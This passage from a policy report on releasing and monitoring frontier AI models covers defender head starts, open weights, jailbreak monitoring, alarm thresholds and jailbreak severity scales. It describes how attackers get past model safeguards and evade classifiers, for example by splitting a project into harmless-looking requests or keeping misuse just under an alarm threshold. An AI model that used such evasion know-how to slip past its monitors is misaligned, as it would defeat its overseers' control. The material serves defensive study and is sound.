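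Expected value would also favour the limited release if the chance of catastrophe were above about 5%, or if the harm from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 1,000. A developer who can't rule out either possibility shouldn't put much trust in the 75.5. The worst-case rule has a different problem. Someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any capable model, so the rule forbids nearly everything unless people agree on which catastrophes are plausible, and to do that they have to judge probabilities. The zeros in the bottom row are doubtful too, because not releasing may leave defenders without a tool they need.

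Ziosi and colleagues mention a less extreme method called robust decision making, which planners use for climate and disaster risks. Planners test each option in many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. In the table, that is probably the limited release. Ziosi and colleagues say such methods are still largely untested for frontier AI.

For most releases, it seems sensible to combine the rules as nuclear regulators do. The developer first rejects any option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds a limit, preferably one set by someone else, and then chooses among the rest by expected value. The limit needs a safety margin, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires, partly because attackers may get round the safeguards. In the uplift example, a jailbreak that stays open for 30 days raises the yearly rate from 0.195 to 0.345.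 A developer with a limit of 0.30 should not release that model, even though its rate is below the limit on the first day.

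## Choosing when to release and who gets access first

A model that exceeds a risk limit today may meet it in three months, or now if fewer people can use it. The developer therefore has to choose a release date and a group of users. That choice affects what the developer and its attackers learn.

| Option | What the developer learns | What attackers learn | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
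| Full release of a hosted model | How real users and attackers behave, within days | A lot, since anyone can query it | It can close access but not undo harm |
| Staged release | The same, but more slowly | A little more at each stage | Yes, with fewer people exposed so far |
| Vetted access first | How defenders use the model, but little about attackers | Little, unless someone leaks access | Yes |
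| Delay | What its own testers find | Nothing about this system, though they may get a similar one | Yes |
| No release | The same as delay, if testing continues | The same as delay | Yes, by releasing later |
| Open weights | What outsiders choose to report | The most, in private | No |

A bank can also run a new fraud detector alongside the old one and record which payments the new one would have blocked. Because the new detector doesn't stop any payments, fraudsters learn nothing about it and have nothing to adapt to. The bank therefore learns how the detector handles current fraud, but very little about how fraudsters will respond to it.

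The best-known early staged release is that of GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the largest version. OpenAI watched for misuse in the meantime and reported no strong evidence of it. But in August two computer science graduates published their own model of the same size, so for about the last two months OpenAI was withholding a model when people could already download a similar one. OpenAI could have stopped the releases at any stage, but it couldn't recall weights it had already published.

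### Giving defenders a head start

A model that finds software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. *The Oracle's Gambit* works out how long a laboratory should give only defenders access to such a model.

The laboratory moves first by picking a window of W weeks. Defenders get the new model immediately, while attackers have to use the previous one until the window ends and the new model becomes public. If W is zero, both sides get it immediately. The laboratory can also keep it from everyone for all 48 weeks of the game.

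The two sides then run the race described earlier over a few flaws, with the defender working towards shipping a tested patch and the attacker towards an exploit. Each side attempts one step on one flaw per week. Users take nine weeks to install a patch, and the attacker can also wait for one and work backwards from it. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on which model that side has. Once an exploit works, the attacker can use it every week, and each use does damage of

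d · (1 − share of users who have installed the patch),

where d is 1 for each flaw. The laboratory wants to minimise the total damage, plus a small cost for the defender's work, plus 0.05 for every week it keeps the model from the public. For each possible W, the paper solves the race backwards from the last week. It then picks the W that is best for the laboratory.

A simpler calculation shows why a head start helps. If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper puts κ at 0.31 for finding a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker needs about 1/0.31 + 1/0.26 = 7.1 weeks. Adding up the steps for one flaw gives:

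| Models in use | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have GPT-4o | 39.3 weeks | 34.7 weeks |
| Both have Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview; the attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

In the full game with two flaws, moving both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency (presumably the share of weeks with an attack) from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare barely changed, from −13.79 to −13.22, where −1 is roughly the damage from one attack on a flaw nobody has patched. Patches also arrived sooner, which probably explains why more frequent attacks didn't do more damage. When only the defender had Mythos Preview, welfare rose to −9.47. The best release window for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks, which improved welfare by 3.48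 compared with immediate public release and cut the attack frequency to 0.27.

The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 24 weeks. With one flaw instead of two, the best window was only 12 weeks. More flaws seem to require a longer window, but the method can handle at most three, while real defenders face thousands. Nobody can extrapolate that far from two results.

The cost of delay is also assumed, not measured. *The Oracle's Gambit* tried a range of costs and chose 0.05 per week because the best window then falls between zero and the full 48 weeks, so this choice partly determined the intermediate result. At that cost, a 24-week window gains 3.48 and loses 1.2 to delay. If the weekly cost were above 0.145, a 24-week window would be worse than immediate release, although a shorter one might still be better.

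The success probabilities came from GPT-5.1 playing the roles of five experts. When the paper varied the probabilities by as much as these simulated experts disagreed, a head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials. But because one model produced all the estimates, they may all be wrong in the same direction. The paper says that attackers finish first because they have fewer steps, but under its own probabilities the defender is faster on average with GPT-4o. Attackers pull ahead only with later models, because the simulated experts' estimates improved most for writing exploits. Anyone who disagrees with those estimates has less reason to expect defenders to need a head start.

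The game also lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got with each flaw, which no real defender can do. The paper argues that this doesn't affect the choice of window, because the benefit comes from having the better model. That is plausible, but the paper doesn't solve a version in which the attacker's progress is hidden.

Finally, the game assumes that no attacker gets the new model early. Suppose each organisation with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance per month of letting an attacker use the model. Over 24 weeks, the chance that at least one organisation lets an attacker in is 24% with 50 organisations and 67% with 200. This would be much less serious than a theft of the weights, because a laboratory that notices a stolen account can close it. But the laboratory can do nothing about a rival that releases an equally capable model.

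### Which actors a restriction slows

Commey starts from the possibility that sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a similar model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign one. A small hospital's security team probably can't do any of these, so withholding the model may slow the hospital more than the attackers.

Let λ be the yearly rate at which a group obtains an adequate substitute, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. Future years count for less, at a discount rate of ρ per year. The expected discounted time that the group has a substitute while the laboratory withholds the model is

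A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ)).

A rises with λ, so withholding gives sophisticated attackers more time with the technology than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster. In Commey's main example, attackers wait 1.05 years on average, defenders wait 1.43 years, and ρ is 0.35. A is then 2.09 years for attackers and 1.90 years for defenders, so attackers get about two months more.

That doesn't mean the laboratory should release the model. If a group would gain q from having it, an immediate release increases the group's expected capability t years later by

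q · e^(−λt),

because the group might have found a substitute by then anyway. With q equal to 1 for everyone, release adds 0.39 for sophisticated attackers after one year and 0.50 for defenders. But it adds nearly the full 1 for opportunists, people who would misuse an easily available model but wouldn't go looking for a substitute. Whether release is worthwhile depends heavily on how many opportunists there are and how much harm they do.

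Commey also derives a threshold for when open weights are better than controlled access. Let θ be the yearly net loss from open release if sophisticated attackers had no substitutes, divided by the yearly harm they would do with the model. Open release is better when their rate of substitution is above

ρθ / (1 − θ).

If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold is 0.35, so open release is better if attackers would take less than 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.9, the average must be less than four months. If opportunists or irreversible harms raise θ to 1 or more, no rate of substitution is fast enough to make open release better. The threshold falls when defenders achieve more by working independently on different software, provided that open release reaches sufficiently more defenders than controlled access does.

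For a defender-first window, the important event is that defenders deploy protection before attackers get a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ per year and the window lasts τ years, the probability of this is

μ / (μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

With the 168-day window from *The Oracle's Gambit*, this gives:

| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | Defenders take 4.8 months on average | Defenders take 5 weeks on average |
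|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 58% | 91% |
| 6 months | 49% | 83% |
| 1 month | 17% | 45% |

The top left figure uses Commey's example rates. Extending that window forever would raise the figure only to 72%, while deploying patches four times as fast would raise it to 91%. A laboratory planning a head start should therefore probably put more effort into helping defenders deploy patches than into arguing for extra months.

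Commey then compared four policies: controlled access, a defender-first window, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. In the main example, the best policy was giving defenders access for 1.72 years before releasing the weights openly with safeguards. Releasing those weights immediately was almost as good. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, open weights with safeguards did best in 44%, the defender-first window in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with few restrictions in 7%.

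Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the arguments rather than estimating them from data, so those percentages aren't probabilities that each policy is right. They also depend a lot on the input ranges. Controlled access did best in 8% of combinations with narrow ranges and 32% with wide ones. The formulas are more useful than the rankings because a developer can use them to identify what it has to estimate. The hardest quantity to estimate is how soon attackers would get a substitute. Commey cites a UK AI Security Institute finding from July 2026 that, on cyber tasks, leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months in 2025. Attackers may need longer than the current lag to put a published model to use, or less time if they can steal one.

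### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had begun giving defenders a head start before either paper appeared. In April 2026 it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to secure their software. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use.

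The partners found flaws quickly. By Anthropic's first update in May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws by July. That total comes from a survey of some partners, and fewer than half of them disclosed how many they had patched.

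Anthropic was also scanning open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. There, the number of repairs was low however one counts:

| Date in 2026 | Flaws counted | Patched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| Early November | 37,966 findings by the model | 217 | 0.6% |
| Late November | 5,087 flaws in 680 projects | 629 | 12% |

The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The 0.6% understates how well maintainers are coping, because Anthropic hadn't yet reported most of the findings to them. But it is a fair measure of how much of the model's output had led to a confirmed repair. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.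 If that average covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, it leaves out the slow cases, just as an average over successful testers does.

Patrick Garrity, who tracks the project for VulnCheck, also doubts the quality of the findings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that way. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans. The maintainers of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine, according to VulnCheck. Duplicates also rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which suggests that many findings sat in a queue while other people discovered the same flaws.

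Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. But publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so outsiders can't check everything immediately. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses this problem. It commits to each finding in advance but, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, reveals the flaw only after a disclosure period ends.

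Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's criticisms against Anthropic's dashboard and concluded that some were sound and others rested on a misreading. He also points out that outsiders can see only the open-source work. When Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches a flaw in its own products, the repair doesn't appear in the public figures. Such companies can also patch faster than volunteers, so the public figures probably understate how much Glasswing achieved. But nobody knows by how much, and Anthropic (2026) itself said in October that the project hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough.

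No one knows how many attacks the head start prevented. By November, VulnCheck had found evidence of attacks on only 2 of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could mean defenders patched the flaws in time, or that attackers had little use for them.

The head start also left out most defenders. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations, bringing the total to around 200, but said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Starting with the most important software makes sense, because one repair at Microsoft protects everyone who installs it. But such a repair does much less for a water company whose weak point is its own old, badly configured network.

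Some excluded organisations could go to a competitor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity research in May. CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners* describes banks in Britain and elsewhere that could use OpenAI's tool but not Mythos, and says the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 about as capable on its attack simulations. This helped the banks, but it also suggested that the defenders' head start might be short. Given the institute's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a skilled attacker may have had a substitute for Mythos within weeks. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, to the public nine weeks after Glasswing began.

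In October 2026, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of vetted access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cyber work, which limits attackers but also hinders defenders. The broadest level, Defense Access, is open to small utilities, regional hospitals and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Red Team Access lets vetted organisations simulate attacks on systems they have permission to test. Specialized Access is for testers of systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government.

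Todd describes a test of the first two levels on simulated multi-stage attacks. The public version blocked every attempt at the first prompt, and Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. With Red Team Access, the model blocked none and completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. On these tasks, someone who is granted Red Team Access or steals an account that has it faces no technical barrier, so safety depends on Anthropic's vetting and monitoring of users. A developer setting up a similar programme should therefore have its red team attack the application process and the customers' account security, as well as the model.

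### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never fix the copies people have downloaded, and every user can remove the safeguards. The developer therefore has to settle several questions before release that the developer of a hosted model can revisit later.

Most importantly, it has to judge the harm from the model without safeguards. In the earlier example of large-scale attacks, the model added 0.195 successes a year with safeguards and 0.52 without them. A hosted release could pass a limit of 0.40 while the safeguards held, but an open release should fail it. Default safeguards may still reduce the number of opportunists, as Commey argues, because some people won't bother to remove them, but the case for release can't rely on them to stop a determined attacker.

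The developer also has to test what the model could do after someone else trains it further. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025 by training them adversarially to see how dangerous they could become. The developer's risk estimate has to cover several years, during which people will build better tools around the weights and find cheaper ways to run them. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run Kimi K3, whose weights it published in July 2026. The need for that much hardware stops many casual misusers from running the model at first, but probably not permanently.

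The case for openness is still good despite all this. Hospitals and governments can run an open model on their own machines without sharing their data with a foreign company. Researchers can examine it, and no company can withdraw it or decide who counts as a defender. If the most dangerous attackers already have something equivalent, withholding the weights denies defenders a tool without taking one from those attackers.

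An incident in July 2026 supports part of this argument. An AI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. According to Commey, the staff then used an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on their own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The incident doesn't show that every such model should be open, because a private copy for vetted incident responders, or an emergency exemption from a hosted model's filters, would have solved the same problem.

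A developer can also try to make the weights less dangerous before publishing them, for example by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This may not reduce the danger much, because hacking also draws on general skills. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's cyber abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and few developers would want to remove those skills.

Removing training material has one clear advantage over adding a filter, because users can't switch the removal off. But an attacker with the weights can train the model on the missing material. Before relying on this method, a developer should measure the cost of restoring the missing ability. If a few thousand dollars is enough, the removal mainly stops opportunists.

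Commey notes that Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted model for eleven days before publishing the weights. Hosting a model first is a sensible precaution because the developer can still cancel the weight release if something goes wrong. But eleven days is very little time to discover a problem. If attackers would take 30 days on average to find a serious misuse, there is a 69% chance that they would find none in the first 11 days.

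### When to wait and when to try

Delay is most useful when attackers adapt quickly and the developer can use the time to improve its defences. Take the earlier case in which a system brings a benefit of 1 per day and does harm of 5 per exposed day. Suppose that repairs take three days now, that some extra work before launch would cut this to one day, and that the system will be obsolete a year from now whenever it launches. The net benefit per day is then:

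| Mean discovery time | With 3-day repairs | With 1-day repairs | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 0.85 | 0.95 | 37 days |
| 30 days | 0.55 | 0.84 | 128 days |
| 5 days | −0.88 | 0.17 | Anything under a year |

For example, with a discovery time of 30 days, launching now brings 365 × 0.545 = 199 over the year. Launching after 128 days with faster repairs brings about the same over the remaining 237 days. When attackers find weaknesses more often, the developer makes more repairs, so it gains more from making them quickly.

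A small early trial is better when the developer doesn't know how fast attackers will adapt and can't find out from its own testers. It works only if it includes people who attack the system. Suppose that after a full release, attackers are equally likely to take 5 days or 30 to find a way to break the system, and each repair takes three days. On average, a full release would do more harm than good. The developer tries the system on 5% of its users for 30 days, and nobody breaks it.

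A quiet month is weak evidence of safety if the trial also attracts only 5% of the attackers' effort. Discovery then takes 20 times as long, or 100 days in the bad case and 600 in the good one, so the chance of a quiet month is 74% in the bad case and 95% in the good one. Seeing one lowers the probability of the bad case only from 50% to 44%, which is not enough to justify a full release. If the developer instead pays outsiders to attack the trial as hard as they would attack a full release, it should see about four breaks in the bad case and one in the good case, which is enough of a difference to change the decision. Vetted customers such as Glasswing's partners can't provide this information, because they aren't trying to misuse the model.

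A trial that exposes the system to real attackers makes sense only if the developer can tolerate the harm from a successful attack. A bank can accept fraud on 5% of its accounts to learn how fraudsters respond. If the harm would be irreversible, the developer should use only hired testers as attackers and wait until they have finished before opening access to the public.

Delaying release achieves little if the developer has no plan for the extra time, or if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. Even if other help is available, delay may keep the model from opportunists, so the developer should check whether they can get that help too.

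Waiting also gains little for most filters and detectors. Suppose a bank's old detector now stops 40% of fraud, and the new one will stop 80% at first and 60% once fraudsters adapt. If the bank waits six months, it will stop only 40% of fraud in the meantime, and fraudsters will still take just as long to adapt once the new detector arrives. Unless the bank is using the time to raise the 60%, it should switch now.

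## Monitoring after release and deciding when to restrict access

A developer can't start repairing a weakness until it knows that attackers have found one, so it has to keep checking after launch. How often it should check depends on the expected discovery time. Suppose the developer runs a full check every c days. A weakness that attackers find at a random moment then goes unnoticed for c/2 days on average. If attackers find a weakness about every F days, each exposed day does harm h, and each check costs k, the daily cost of checks and late discoveries is about

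k/c + hc/(2F),

which is lowest when

c = √(2kF/h).

The earlier system brings a benefit of 1 a day and does harm of 5 per exposed day. If each check reduces the total benefit by 0.5, the developer should check every 2.4 days if attackers take 30 days to find a weakness, and every day if they take 5 days.

A developer who doesn't know whether attackers take 5 days or 30 should start with daily checks, because that mistake would cost less. Daily checks cost 0.18 a day more than necessary if attackers take 30 days, while checking every 2.4 days costs 0.43 a day more than necessary if they take 5. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching an open weakness, the average delay rises from 0.5 to 1.5 times the interval between checks, and the best interval for the 30-day case falls from 2.4 days to 1.4.

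### Which signals to watch

Classifiers can screen every session but will miss some attacks, so staff also need to audit a random sample of sessions, including ones that no classifier flagged. Random audits measure common misuse well but often miss rare misuse. If staff read 1% of sessions, an attacker who needs 30 sessions has a 74% chance that nobody reads any of them. Staff can catch more misuse by also reading sessions that look suspicious. They should count the misuse they find this way separately, because that count rises when they search harder, even if misuse hasn't increased.

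Blocked attempts can give a developer some warning before an attack succeeds. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If attempts are independent, each has about a 7% chance of success, so an attacker fails about 14 times on average before succeeding. A developer who links blocked attempts to accounts may notice the attacker before then. Linking attempts won't catch someone who practised on another model first.

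Outsiders can also report jailbreaks, though few companies make this easy. AI Frontiers says OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report one. Anthropic has since opened a channel for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 on HackerOne, a platform that handles reports of security flaws. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, has had companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for fixing them, so a lack of reports may mean that researchers have given up.

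Developers can also monitor the prices of jailbreaks that people sell. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer watches black markets and social media, and buys a jailbreak if its price falls to what a novice might pay. A falling price could mean that jailbreaks have become easier to find or that the ones on sale work badly, so the developer has to test what it buys. Buying jailbreaks also rewards the sellers, who may then look for more.

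Repeated testing gives a clearer trend if the testers, the budget and the definition of success stay the same. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 each in July 2026. If the cost of breaking a model fell from $3,000 to $300 in a month under the same test, the developer would have a strong reason to act. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests each new model on a private set of attacks. In November 2026, it reported that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Such results describe a model around the time of its release, so monitoring requires repeating the test on the same model months later, with new attacks.

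Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has a mechanism for its members to share information about threats, according to its director's congressional testimony in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). A competitor's warning is especially useful because jailbreaks often work on more than one model.

Real-world harm is the most important signal to monitor, but it is usually the last to arrive. Police investigating a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used. Still, harm reports are the only way to check whether the developer's estimate of h was right. For open-weight models, they are also one of the few signals available, since the developer can't see how people use their copies.

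### When detections fall

Suppose a developer's classifiers detected 40 attacks last month and 20 this month. If they caught 40% of attacks in both months, the number of attacks fell from 100 to 50. If attackers learned to evade them and the catch rate fell from 40% to 20%, there were 100 attacks in both months, and the number that went undetected rose from 60 to 80. The developer would see the same drop in detections in either case, so it could mistake a worsening problem for an improvement.

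When the number of detected attacks falls from one month to the next, the developer can test whether there were fewer attacks or more of them evaded detection. To do this, staff pose as attackers in planted sessions without telling the people who do the monitoring. If the classifiers catch 40 of 100 planted sessions in both months, real attacks have probably fallen. If they catch 40 in the first month and 20 in the second, attackers have probably become better at evading detection. The planted sessions need to include new variants, since attackers will have moved on from the old ones.

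As another check, the developer can audit random sessions and measure what share of the harmful ones auditors find the classifiers had already flagged. If auditors find 2 harmful sessions a day, they will have about 60 after a month, which is just enough to tell a 40% share from a 20% one. Neither check helps if the auditors can't recognise the misuse, for example because an attacker has split a project into requests that each look harmless.

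Attackers may also have gone to another company's model. That is good news for the developer, but it doesn't make the public any safer.

### A daily alarm

Staff need a rule for when a rise in the audit count is large enough to act on. Suppose audits normally find 2 harmful sessions a day and an alarm sounds when they find 7 or more. If harmful sessions occur independently at a steady average rate of m a day, the count follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of finding exactly n is

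e^(−m) · mⁿ / n!.

With m = 2, the chance of 7 or more in a day is 0.45%, so a false alarm occurs about once every 220 days. If misuse rises fourfold, m is 8, and the alarm has a 69% chance of sounding each day and a 90% chance within two days.

Moving the threshold trades false alarms against delay:

| Alarm sounds at | Average time between false alarms | Chance per day of catching a fourfold rise | Average time to catch a doubling |
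|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19 days | 0.90 | 2.7 days |
| 6 | 60 days | 0.81 | 4.7 days |
| 7 | 220 days | 0.69 | 9 days |
| 8 | 2.5 years | 0.55 | 20 days |
| 9 | 11.5 years | 0.41 | 47 days |

The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Lowering it from 7 to 6 adds about 4.4 false alarms a year. If a fourfold rise begins about every 100 days, the lower threshold also detects each one 0.22 days sooner on average, which reduces unnoticed misuse by 0.8 days a year. The lower threshold is therefore worthwhile only if a day of unnoticed misuse does more damage than about 5.5 false alarms, which is surely true of help with weapons but may not be true of petty fraud.

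The Poisson model underestimates how often false alarms occur if harmful sessions come in clusters. Suppose they always come in pairs, with an average of one pair a day. The mean is still 2 sessions a day, but the alarm sounds falsely once every 53 days. Counting accounts instead of sessions removes some of this clustering. The developer also has to adjust for growth in traffic. If traffic doubles and staff still audit the same share of it, the normal daily count rises to 4 and the same alarm sounds falsely every nine days.

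### Cumulative sums for slow changes

A daily alarm forgets yesterday's count, so it is slow to catch a small rise that lasts. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the evidence from day to day. Each day the developer calculates

S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's count − 3)

and sounds an alarm when S reaches 6. The 3 is halfway between the normal rate of 2 and the doubled rate of 4 that the developer wants to catch. On ordinary days the count is usually below 3 and S stays near zero. If audits find 4, 3, 5, 4 and 5 harmful sessions on successive days, S goes 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, and the alarm sounds on the fifth day. The daily alarm would have stayed silent throughout.

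| | Daily alarm at 7 | Cumulative sum, alarm at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between false alarms | 220 days | 410 days |
| Average time to catch a doubling | 9 days | 6.2 days |
| Average time to catch a fourfold rise | 1.5 days | 1.7 days |

The cumulative sum catches a doubling sooner than the daily alarm and gives about half as many false alarms. The daily alarm is slightly faster for a large jump, so it makes sense to run both. Together they would produce at most about two and a half false alarms a year.

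An attacker who knows the rule can still stay under it. One who raises the average count only from 2 to 2.5 would go unnoticed for about two months. If audits cover 1% of sessions, that increase means an extra 50 harmful sessions a day.

### Monitoring with the power to revoke access

Singh (2026) shows in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that approval tests cannot bound harm that begins after testing ends, so a system that passes every test before launch still needs monitoring. Singh then used AI agents on simulated tasks to test a monitor that could permanently revoke access.

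The monitor compares the record so far with a range of possible violation rates, so an adversary can't hide by choosing a rate that it wasn't built to catch. Let p be the highest violation rate that the developer considers normal, and suppose there have been K violations in t tasks. For any higher rate r, the ratio

(r/p)^K · ((1 − r)/(1 − p))^(t − K)

measures how much better r explains the record than p does. The monitor averages this ratio over many values of r. It revokes access once the average reaches 1/α, where α is the largest acceptable chance of revoking access by mistake at any time during the deployment.

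For example, suppose p is 10% and α is 5%, so access ends when the average reaches 20. Suppose also that the monitor uses only rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. Three violations spread evenly over eight tasks give an average of 5.5, so access continues. A fourth violation in those eight tasks would raise the average to 37 and end access.

Singh ran 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, against an adversary that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current score. There were 12.00 violations per deployment without the monitor and 3.81 with it. The monitor revoked access in 45 of the 48 deployments, and it raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack. A similar monitor that looked for only one violation rate allowed 4.71 violations per deployment.

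However, the average number of tasks the agents carried out also fell, from 24.00 to 12.21, so some of the improvement came from the agents doing less work. Violations per task carried out fell less steeply, from 0.50 to 0.31.

Singh's monitor also needs a reliable record of every violation, which a developer who audits 1% of sessions lacks. The method seems best suited to an AI agent whose results someone can check, such as one that makes payments. Permanent revocation is easier to accept for one customer's account than for a whole model.

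### Rating how severe a jailbreak is

A count of harmful sessions doesn't show how much harm each could do. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale for describing a jailbreak that helps with cyberattacks. It has four axes:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have;
- breadth, or how many different attack tasks it works on;
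- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack;
- discoverability, or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The developer adds up the four scores and converts the total to a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. The developer may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single very dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that is worse when combined with others.

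Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had let a model find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, it would have been severe, because it would have given attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. A jailbreak that lets a model find the same flaw today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects it.

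A developer therefore has to rate jailbreaks again as circumstances change. A jailbreak's capability gain falls as other tools improve, and its discoverability rises when someone posts the technique online. The comparison with other tools also has the weakness described earlier for uplift, because once jailbreaks unlock the same ability in several companies' models, each company can rate its own jailbreak as minor.

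Adding the scores may understate some dangers. If every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, a jailbreak that scores 4 on capability gain and 0 on the other axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on each. But the first could give a skilled attacker a new ability, while the second may be only a nuisance. The developer's freedom to raise the level is meant to handle such cases, but it helps only if the developer is willing to use it.

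Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls the four criteria a solid foundation but criticises them for leaving out context. Anthropic modelled its proposal on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS scores don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does, and Resilient Cyber cites research that found ranking flaws by CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based deadlines with a decision method that considers this context. Context matters for jailbreaks too, because the same technique is much more dangerous when used on an agent that controls a company's servers than on a shop's chatbot.

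Resilient Cyber also objects to developers maintaining the scale that rates their own models. It would prefer that an independent body maintain it, such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The proposal has since spread from one company to an industry group. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating in November, covering capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

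An agreed scale would also make cases easier to compare. Kahn (2026) reported in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 appeared at least as severe as those that had led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5. With a common scale, outsiders could have checked that judgement against published scores.

### A response table agreed before launch

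Once a popular model is in service, restricting it costs money and angers customers, so people will find reasons to wait. The developer should therefore decide before launch what it will do in response to each kind of evidence. For a hosted general-purpose model, the plan might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Trigger | Who decides, and by when | What permits a return to normal |
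|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | One alarm, or a CJS-1 jailbreak | The analyst on duty, within 24 hours | Two weeks of normal audit counts, with no drop in the share of planted sessions caught |
| Repair | A second alarm within a week, or a CJS-2 jailbreak | The head of safeguards, within 8 hours | A red team that knows the fix can't get past it, and harmless requests still get through |
| Narrow access | A CJS-3 jailbreak, or a repair that is 3 days late | A named executive with no sales targets, within 4 hours | The same tests, after which access widens in stages |
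| Suspend | A CJS-4 jailbreak, or credible evidence of severe harm | Either of two named officers, within 1 hour | Outside testers repeat the tests, the new risk estimate is below the limit, and both officers agree |

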